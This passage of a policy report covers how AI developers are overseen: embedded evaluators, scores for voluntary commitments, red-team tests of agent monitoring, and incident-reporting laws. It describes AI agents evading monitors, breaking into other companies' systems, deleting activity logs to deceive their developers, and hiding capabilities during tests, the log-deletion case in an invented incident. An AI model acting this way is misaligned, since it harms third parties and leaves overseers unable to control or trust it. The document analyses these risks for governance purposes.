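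Other evaluators have weaker rights than METR. Anthropic divides evaluators into three tiers, and METR is so far the only one in the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and says Anthropic is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company they assess and don't depend on it financially. Accenture is a difficult case under that standard because it has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to sell services that use Claude.

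METR's embedded team had started work by the end of November, according to Amodei, so Anthropic has largely kept its promise of access for one evaluator. METR does not appear to have published a separate report from that team. Its two autumn reviews of the August Risk Report continued a series that began before the embedded scheme. It is too early to know whether the access will uncover problems that the earlier reviews missed.

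### OpenAI's narrower version

On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. Apollo will check whether models might secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and also publish its findings.

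Depending on the task, the assessors can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. They can learn much more from these than from a finished model, but they still see less than employees do. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

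Even Apollo, which can talk to staff, works under restrictions. OpenAI approves certain employees in advance, and if anyone else contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. An employee who thinks managers are ignoring a danger therefore probably can't explain it to Apollo without the company knowing. The assessors can ask for access to more employees, and OpenAI says it has a process for confirming what they learn informally.

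OpenAI removes confidential information before the assessors publish. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what it couldn't examine. Apollo's six-person team will stay for four months. If it started at once, it will finish in about March 2027, so its main results were not available by December.

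OpenAI says there are no established standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Companies also have a sound reason to control access, because opening their most secret systems to outsiders means relying on the outsiders' security. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

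This doesn't explain why Anthropic could offer broader access a month earlier. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired along with two other safety employees, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak may have a grievance about being fired, but Apollo's account of its access supports his point.

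Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the scheme plausibly satisfies the White House Accord, but not Altman's pledge. That seems right, because the Accord calls only for an independent assessment of a company's controls, whereas Altman promised access like an employee's. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the Accord but do not appear to have announced any embedded evaluators.

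### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues did the fullest study of whether companies kept a set of voluntary promises. They divided the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from insiders. They then looked for evidence in documents the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met.

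Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6 per cent and settled the rest with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments. For example, it is hard to say when a company has done enough to "advance" privacy.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent, Google with 77 per cent and Microsoft with 73 per cent. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the study's cut-off date. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other companies.

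| Indicator | Companies with sufficient public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its models can do | 16 |
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Reports what its models should not be used for | 15 |
| Shares safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 |
| Tests for all the risks named in the commitments | 2 |
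| Gives its trust and safety team resources or authority | 2 |
| Has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Helps citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies did best where compliance also helped them sell their products or took little effort. Every company described its models' abilities, which is partly advertising. Every company got a point for belonging to a forum, because all had joined a US government consortium on AI safety. Only seven got the further point for a forum that discloses information about risks.

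Four of the 30 indicators concern ways to mark or trace AI-generated audio and images. Companies whose models don't generate audio or images mostly passed these indicators automatically, which could raise their scores by up to 13 percentage points.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but only 17 per cent fits its other results. Three companies got the highest score, two out of three, so the remaining two must have scored one each, which makes the average 16.7 per cent.

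A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence, and describing security measures in detail could help a thief. A company could also earn a point without fully keeping its promise, because Wang and colleagues used only what companies published about themselves, not press reports or leaks. OpenAI, for example, got the point for advancing safety research, even though former staff had said its main team for long-term safety research never received the computing power it was promised.

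The study also can't show whether monitoring works, because none of the 30 indicators measures whether a company monitors how its models behave in use. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state exactly what companies must do, fit the kind of company that signs and require evidence that the public can check. For instance, they suggest that each company publish a report on its actions six months after signing. The White House Accord has a narrower group of signatories than the 2023 commitments but is still vague about what counts as a robust control.

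### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute assesses how well companies protect against AI risks, including risks that no pledge covers. For its July 2026 index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and failed, as did the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral.

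The reviewers used published policies, research, press reports, companies' disclosures and answers to a survey. This is a wider range of evidence than Wang and colleagues used, but most of it is still public. Four of the nine companies, including all three that failed, did not answer the survey. A company could therefore get a worse grade than it deserves because it keeps good practices private, or a better one because it writes well about what it does.

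Companies scored lowest on existential safety, which covers whether a company could keep control of a far more capable system. The reviewers credited companies for work such as reading models' chains of thought, but didn't think such measures could contain a sufficiently capable system. Nobody yet knows how to do that reliably, so a low grade here partly reflects an unsolved scientific problem and isn't evidence that a company broke a promise.

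Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk. The panel included prominent researchers who share the institute's concerns, such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Reviewers who were less worried about losing control of AI would probably have given higher grades. The panel's finding that four companies weakened their promises to pause depends less on the reviewers' views, because anyone can compare the old and new policies.

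Mistral argues that the index penalises open models. Its customers can download the weights and add their own safety controls, and Mistral thinks it is dangerous for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone else. It has a point about monitoring, since a developer can't watch a model that runs on someone else's computer. But the developer can still test the model before release and publish a safety framework. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but wasn't among the twelve companies with frameworks on METR's December 2025 list. Meta, which has also released many open-weight models, came fourth in the index.

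The index may still change how companies behave. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, says it already affects their internal discussions. He notes that few companies showed interest at first, but more than half now answer the survey. The effect on internal discussions is his own assessment, and answering a survey takes a company very little effort.

### Testing the monitoring itself

Attacking a company's monitoring system gives more direct evidence than a score based on its documents. In work published in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks looking for ways to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring the agents it uses internally, and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week test at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research also found several new weaknesses.

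Each weakness could let an agent misbehave unnoticed. Both companies could truthfully have said that they monitored their agents, and no indicator or grade based on their public documents would have revealed the gaps. The tests were voluntary and short, and METR examined only some of Anthropic's systems. Still, the tests show that a company can keep its promise to monitor its models even if a capable agent could evade the monitoring.

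## What monitoring does the law require?

The European Union and three US states require frontier developers to report the most serious incidents, but developers still decide most of what they monitor. If a model breaks into another company's system without hurting anyone, its developer would usually not have to report it in those states. In the EU, whether the developer must report it depends partly on whether it has signed a voluntary code.

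California's law took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. New York's law starts in January 2027, and the most demanding parts of Illinois's law start a year later.

| Law | Who has duties | What they must watch | What they must report, to whom and how fast | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
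| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Systemic risks; the Code of Practice adds monitoring after release | Serious incidents, to the AI Office, without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 (in effect from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers of high-risk systems | How the system performs throughout its life | Serious incidents, to national authorities, within 2 to 15 days | The same |
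| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Whatever the company's own framework sets out, including internal use | Critical safety incidents, to the Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | The same | Critical safety incidents, to an office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
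| Illinois, SB 315 (framework and audits from January 2028) | The same | The same, with a yearly independent audit | Critical safety incidents, to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General, within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three states also give developers 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, about incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

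### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The AI Act regulates models separately from the products built on them. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws, so the EU covers more models. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's other duties, but they lose this exemption if the model carries systemic risk (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026, *Global AI Governance Overview*).

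A provider under Article 55 must test its model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must protect the model against theft and tampering, keep track of serious incidents, and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, with possible remedies. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

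These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, while models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The office can also evaluate a model before release and restrict access to it, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

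### What signing the Code changes

Article 55 doesn't specify how a company should monitor its model or what counts as undue delay. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models provides much of this detail. Signatories agree to monitor a model once it is on the market. Kyrychenko and her co-authors list user feedback, conversations with people the model affects and information about breaches as sources of evidence. Signatories must then decide whether the evidence requires them to update the risk report they give the AI Office. They must also give several independent evaluators free access to the model, including its chain of thought.

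The Code sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of the model's weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

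If the problem continues, the company must send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 applies whether or not a company signs. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the law, while a company that doesn't sign has to show the AI Office that its own methods are adequate. In 2025, Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Help Net Security's August 2026 count of more than 180 signatories refers to a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content.

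### High-risk systems and the Omnibus

Articles 72 and 73 cover high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit decisions and medical devices. Under Article 72, the provider must write a monitoring plan, then collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. This is much closer to the usual meaning of post-deployment monitoring than anything in Article 55.

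Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

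These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that other EU laws already regulate. It also delayed the rule that people must be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a "stop" button or something similar. Until the rules apply, a hospital that finds a dangerous fault in a diagnostic system will have to rely on other laws, such as those on medical devices, to get it reported.

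The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, so for about 16 months the EU will have enforceable rules for the companies that make the most capable models but not for most high-risk products built on them.

### One template in three American states

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it in September 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum reported. New York and Illinois have since copied most of it. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the broader bill New York's legislature first passed imposed wide duties "without adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments aligning it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result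 as a common regulatory model.

All three laws define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Only large developers have to publish a safety framework, and the clauses that set penalties for failing to report mention only large developers. A start-up that has trained such a model but has little revenue therefore has to report a critical safety incident, but faces no civil penalty under these clauses if it doesn't.

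The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk

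Deception by a model doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

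The three laws require a developer's published framework to describe how the company identifies critical safety incidents and manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. The company must then follow its framework or face a penalty. None of the laws specifies which logs to keep or how many agents to monitor. Commitments that used to be voluntary are now legally binding, but each company still decides what to commit to. A developer can be sued for missing some of its internal agents if it committed to monitoring all of them, but it faces much less legal risk if it only committed to monitoring "where appropriate".

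Large developers also have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the company set another reasonable schedule, but the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the state office to agree to it. The summaries and incident reports are confidential. New York's regulator can write further rules, so the state's law could become stricter than California's without another vote in the legislature.

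The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A 2026 New York State Senate bill restates the RAISE Act's limits as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, the same as in Illinois. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover takes in $1 million in less than half an hour, but it could face an EU fine of up to €600 million. In all three states, only the Attorney General can sue for the state penalties. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* notes that members of the public have no right to sue under New York's law, and they have no such right under Illinois's law either.

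### Illinois's audits

Illinois has the strongest check in any of the state laws. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the findings. But the developer chooses the auditor. It can also require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking, as long as the auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes.

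The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require such audits. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The voluntary White House Accord doesn't appear to require this.

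The audit covers only the part of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Incident reporting is in a separate part, so an auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported every incident it should have. The auditor might still find an unreported incident, because the framework must explain how the company identifies incidents and the auditor checks whether the company followed its framework.

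Large developers must also register with the state from January 2027 and pay a share of the scheme's running costs. The Act gives no separate start date for incident reports. Illinois laws passed by the end of May normally take effect the following January, so the reporting duty probably also begins on 1 January 2027.

### Federal law and the states

No federal statute requires frontier developers to monitor their models or report incidents like these. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) finds that Congress had not created any legal power to halt AI systems by early October. The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in July. The two bills described earlier that would strengthen CAISI had not become law either.

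President Trump's Executive Order 14,409 on the security of advanced AI, issued in early June 2026, states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or government clearance before a company develops or releases a model. Testing by CAISI therefore remains voluntary. Perez concludes that the order also gave the government no legal basis for the export controls it imposed on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models that month.

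An earlier executive order, from December 2025, was meant to discourage states from regulating AI. Government Technology reported that states that didn't comply risked losing federal broadband money. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and Illinois passed its Act anyway. At the signing on 6 July, Governor JB Pritzker said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling to, according to the Springfield Business Journal.

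Congress could override the state laws, as an earlier draft of the Great American AI Act would have done for many of them. If a federal law instead left them in place, the New York and Illinois laws would allow each state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own reporting duty. Illinois could do so only if the federal rule also required independent audits.

### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

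South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026. Developers of the largest models must assess risks throughout a model's life and have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. These duties apply to models that meet a threshold of 10^26 operations and other conditions. Developers must give the results to the science ministry, but the Act sets no deadline for reporting individual incidents. A company that ignores an order to correct a breach can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000), but the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Perez mentions a separate Korean law that provides for emergency shutdown of "intelligent information services".

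China's rules for generative AI focus on content. A company that offers such a service to the public must stop any illegal content it finds, correct the model and report to the authorities. The rules exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public in China. China's general cybersecurity rules may still require a report if an attack is serious enough.

Britain has no law that requires frontier developers to monitor their models or to report AI incidents as such. General laws still apply, including one that requires developers to report some leaks of personal data within 72 hours.

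Binding duties are unusual elsewhere too. The working paper *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers rules up to 30 July 2026 in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. Only 22 per cent of the provisions in the study were in binding law, and none of the 19 jurisdictions outside the EU legally required companies to evaluate the models they build.

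### No duty to fund research

None of the EU and American laws in the table requires a company to spend money on long-term safety research, though they do impose other costs. An EU provider, for example, has to pay for evaluations and safeguards. The Code also expects it to use up-to-date methods, which may lead some companies to develop new ones, but a company could comply by applying existing methods to its current products.

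California's SB 53 came closest to funding research, through a planned public computing cluster for safe and ethical AI called CalCompute. The public would pay for the cluster, not developers, and this part of the law takes effect only if the state appropriates the money. Even then, the law would only set up a group of experts to design the cluster. Illinois charges registration fees, but they pay for administering its Act.

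### An invented incident

Suppose a large American developer sells models in the EU and has signed the Code. The developer also uses an unreleased model as an agent that repairs software on its own network. On Monday 1 March 2027, the agent finds a password in an old file and uses it to log into the servers of a parcel company in Rotterdam. It copies delivery schedules, and the parcel company spends $200,000 on the cleanup. Nobody is hurt. The developer's staff discover what happened at 9 a.m. on Wednesday 3 March.

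The developer does not have to report the incident in California, New York or Illinois, because nobody died or was injured, nobody stole the model's weights, and the $200,000 in damage is far below the $1 billion threshold. The incident might appear in the developer's next summary of internal-use risks, up to three months later, but only if the company has assessed its catastrophic risk and chooses to mention it. The Attorney General could still sue if the developer had broken its own framework, for example by leaving this agent unmonitored after promising to monitor all agents.

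Suppose the agent also deleted its activity log to hide the log-in from the developer's monitoring system. This could be the fourth kind of critical safety incident, because the agent was doing ordinary work rather than taking a test designed to provoke deception. The developer would have to decide whether the deletion demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. If it did, the developer would have to report it to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Saturday 6 March, and to California by 18 March.

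The developer might need until 10 March to work out that the deletion was deliberate. In California, the 15 days run from when the developer discovers the critical safety incident, so it could argue for a deadline of 25 March. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which could be well before it is certain.

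The EU AI Act may not cover an unreleased model. Its duties apply to models on the EU market, and its preamble excludes some models that a company uses purely for internal processes. But the Commission treats later versions built from the same large training run as one model, so if the agent is a version of something the developer already sells in Europe, the developer probably has to treat it as covered.

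The Code would then require a first report by Monday 8 March if this was a serious cybersecurity breach. A developer that hadn't signed could argue that it didn't have to report, because the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cyberattacks and $200,000 may not count as serious harm to property. Articles 72 and 73 wouldn't apply, since they won't yet be in effect and a software repair agent is unlikely to be a high-risk system.

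| Regime | The agent logs in without hiding it | The agent also deceives its developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU, signatory of the Code | 8 March, if the Act covers the model and the breach is serious | The same |
| EU, non-signatory | Without undue delay, but only if the harm meets the Act's definition | The same |
| EU, high-risk systems | None | None |
| California | None | 18 March, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
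| New York and Illinois | None | 9 a.m. on 6 March, on the same condition |
| US federal law on AI | None | None |
| AI laws in South Korea, China and the UK | No report with a fixed deadline | No report with a fixed deadline |

The victim may have to report more than the developer does. If the agent had copied customers' names and addresses, the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, would normally have required the parcel company to tell the Dutch data protection authority within 72 hours.

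Repeating the incident wouldn't necessarily change the answer. If the agent had broken into 40 companies and caused $200,000 of damage at each, the $8 million total would still be far below the American threshold. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 and the EU's Act that found no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report, no duty to report near-misses, and no way to escalate a case because the harm might be irreversible.

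Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so any duty to report the attack under California law would have depended mainly on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining the power to do so. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August 2026, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler represents model providers, so he may have seen the requests.

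One set of questions covered safety, security, independent evaluation and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set covered copyright and transparency, and went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

It isn't entirely clear how much legal force the requests had. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but Mätzler reports that these were titled "Simple request for information". A company doesn't have to answer a simple request about an AI system, as opposed to a model, but it can be fined for a false answer. If a company's answer about a model is inadequate, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation.

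The Commission's language became tougher in September. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. Regnier also called the Act "fully enforced", which was an overstatement because the high-risk rules were more than a year away.

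The Commission appears not to have imposed any fine or ordered any recall under the model rules by early December. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The Commission does impose large fines under other digital laws. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports €890 million in penalties against Google in July.

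The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, but the one for the general public excludes breaches of Article 55, such as a developer hiding a serious incident. Employees and contractors of a model provider can report such breaches anonymously, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider.

California's enforcement is hard to follow because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. For example, outsiders can't look up whether OpenAI filed a report on the Hugging Face attack. California must publish anonymised totals every year starting in January 2027, New York in January 2028 and Illinois in January 2029. If only one or two companies report in a year, the totals may have to be very vague to keep the companies anonymous.

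### Who reads the reports

In 2024 the Commission planned to employ more than 140 people in the AI Office. Because these staff also support research and innovation and handle other parts of the Act, far fewer than 140 are available to check safety reports. The Commission has since appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing models. According to etailment, it is also building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on companies' own results.

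California, Illinois and New York gave the monitoring work to existing agencies. California's Office of Emergency Services and Illinois's emergency agency mainly prepare for disasters such as fires and floods, while New York is setting up a new office inside its financial regulator. Headcounts for the three states' AI teams are not readily available. Illinois can charge developers for the staff it needs. If the scheme cost $3 million a year to run and six companies split that equally, each would pay $500,000 a year, roughly the cost of one senior AI researcher.

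## Can voluntary or statutory monitoring give early warning?

Monitoring can warn of harms that build up gradually or appear first in a smaller form, as long as someone with authority reads the warning in time. There is little evidence that it can warn of a sudden catastrophe with no smaller precursor. A legal duty can make companies report more warnings, but it does much less to help them spot danger or get anyone to act on them.

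### What foresight requires

Early warning requires a signal that reaches someone able to act on it in time to prevent the harm. OpenAI received its first security alert two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, which was early enough, but the staff who saw the alert let the test continue.

The chance of a timely response is therefore the product of three probabilities: that the company detects the danger, that it then tells someone with authority, and that this person then acts in time. If, for example, these are 50, 40 and 50 per cent for a dangerous fault in an AI agent, the chance of a timely response is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. The table shows how hypothetical changes in the law would affect this chance.

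| Situation | Detection | Reporting | Action | Timely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary monitoring | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| The law requires reports | 50% | 90% | 50% | 22.5% |
| The law requires reports, and companies look less hard | 35% | 90% | 50% | 15.8% |
| The law requires reports, and the authority has staff and can order a halt | 50% | 90% | 80% | 36% |
| The same, with better monitoring methods | 80% | 90% | 80% | 57.6% |

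A duty to report mainly raises the second probability. Better detection depends on methods researchers have yet to develop, and better action depends on an authority's staff and powers. A reporting duty could even reduce detection, because a company that must report whatever it finds has a reason to find less. In this example, though, detection would have to fall from 50 per cent to below about 22 per cent before the duty did more harm than good.

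A report can also come too late to help. If California's 15-day deadline had run from OpenAI's first alert on 27 June, a report could have arrived as late as 12 July, the day after the break-in began.

### The case for leaving monitoring to companies

Supporters of voluntary monitoring point out that developers hold the data. Developers can read their agents' logs, compare them with internal tests and change a faulty monitor the same day, while laws take months or years to change. A law written in 2023, when most people used AI as a chatbot, might have required checks on single conversations, and those checks would miss a plan spread across hundreds of agents.

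Stein and colleagues agree that voluntary cooperation is more flexible than compulsion. They point to Britain's Office for National Statistics, which regularly receives aggregated data from payment companies, as a possible model for AI.

Supporters also worry that the risk of fines would make reports less candid. An engineer who writes up a near-miss for colleagues can guess at the cause and admit a mistake. If the same document might lead to a fine, lawyers will want to edit it first, and the authority will get a later and less useful account.

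But a company can hold data without sharing it. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, reported that AI companies had declined to commit to voluntarily sharing information with public bodies. Some companies have since published broad usage statistics. Stein and colleagues add that voluntary sharing depends on goodwill, which biases what governments learn. Governments may get the most information from the companies they are least worried about.

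A law can require monitoring and leave the method to the company, as California's does, which weakens the argument about speed. The company may choose a poor method, but it can replace that method without waiting for the legislature. The argument about candour is harder to answer, and the best reply comes from aviation.

### The case for a legal duty

Voluntary promises have proved unreliable under competition. Several developers weakened their pledges to pause, and Wang and colleagues found that compliance with the 2023 White House commitments ranged from 13 to 83 per cent. A legal duty covers companies that would never have signed a pledge. It also protects a careful company from a competitor that saves money by monitoring less.

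Authorities also need comparable data. Suppose three developers each see an agent delete part of its own activity log, and each treats it as an oddity. An authority that receives three reports in the same format may recognise a fault in a training method that all three companies use.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue for adverse-event reporting, in which companies and users report harm or other unwanted events to a central body. California's governor had asked for the report, which came out three months before he signed SB 53. They recommend compulsory reporting for developers, voluntary reporting for users, and a narrow initial definition of a reportable event, because earlier systems in other fields sometimes collected so many reports that the useful ones were hard to find. They also point out that a regulator can learn about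 new kinds of harm this way without listing them in advance.

The strongest reply is that people often ignore reporting duties. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of bad reactions to vaccines. They think reporting works better when the regulator and the person reporting both want to find the problem, or when the law protects those who report. A developer whose AI agent has broken into another company's systems may prefer to keep the incident secret.

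Governments also need staff to read the reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling compulsory reports of cyber incidents will cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be much greater. Even $1 billion over that period would be $100 million a year, ten times CAISI's regular budget. AI reporting should cost less because there are far fewer frontier developers than organisations that suffer cyberattacks. But a state that passes a reporting law and hires only three people to run it will mostly collect reports without analysing them.

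### Looking ahead instead of counting harm

Some people think both sides are arguing about the wrong thing, because an incident report, whether voluntary or required by law, records something that has already happened. That is too late for a disaster that only has to happen once, such as the release of an engineered virus. On this view, warning has to come from leading indicators, independent access to unfinished models, and scenario work, which means imagining a particular disaster and asking what signs would precede it.

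The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, recommends in *Safe before sale* (2023) that developers tell regulators about large training runs, and the safety precautions for them, while still planning the runs. Developers would report again during training and before and after release. Governments were unprepared for ChatGPT, and early notice would give them time to prepare for the next such model. The institute also suggests a register of advanced chips to help regulators notice large training runs that companies had not declared.

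Scenario exercises can require few resources. An official could ask a developer which alert would sound if an agent got out of a test at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, who would read it, and whether that person could stop the test. If OpenAI had run this exercise in spring 2026, it might have learned that its on-call staff would treat messages between agents as a software fault.

Leading indicators cover only what someone thought to measure. A rising score on a hacking test does not show when or why an agent will attack a real company, and a model that recognises the test may hide what it can do. Incident reports can cover events nobody expected and give others early warning. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic apparently went back through its old tests and found break-ins by its own models. Without incident reports, an authority would also lose its best means of checking its forecasts.

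### What 480 incidents show

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, by Ummara Mumtaz, Rabi Noor and Summaya Mumtaz, compares AI incidents with legal duties. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database and kept those from 2020 to 2026 that concerned how organisations manage AI after release. They then removed cases of deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes, which left 480.

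A program searched the news reports and database entries for signs of compliance with nine provisions of the EU AI Act, the EU's privacy law (the GDPR) and a voluntary risk framework from the US standards agency, NIST. It counted words such as "recall" or "shutdown" as signs that an organisation had withdrawn a system. The program classed each incident as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking enough evidence.

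| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| No evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires | 77.1% of 480 incidents |
| No evidence of a serious-incident report under Article 73 | 82.9% of the incidents to which it would apply |
| Someone recalled, suspended or removed the system | 57.5% of incidents |
| Outsiders detected the problem | 95.0% (456 incidents) |
| Internal monitoring detected the problem | 5.0% (24 incidents) |

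Of the incidents detected by internal monitoring, 87.5 per cent showed at least partial compliance with Article 72, compared with 5.3 per cent of those detected by outsiders. The researchers conclude that internal monitoring may be the most effective single improvement an organisation can make.

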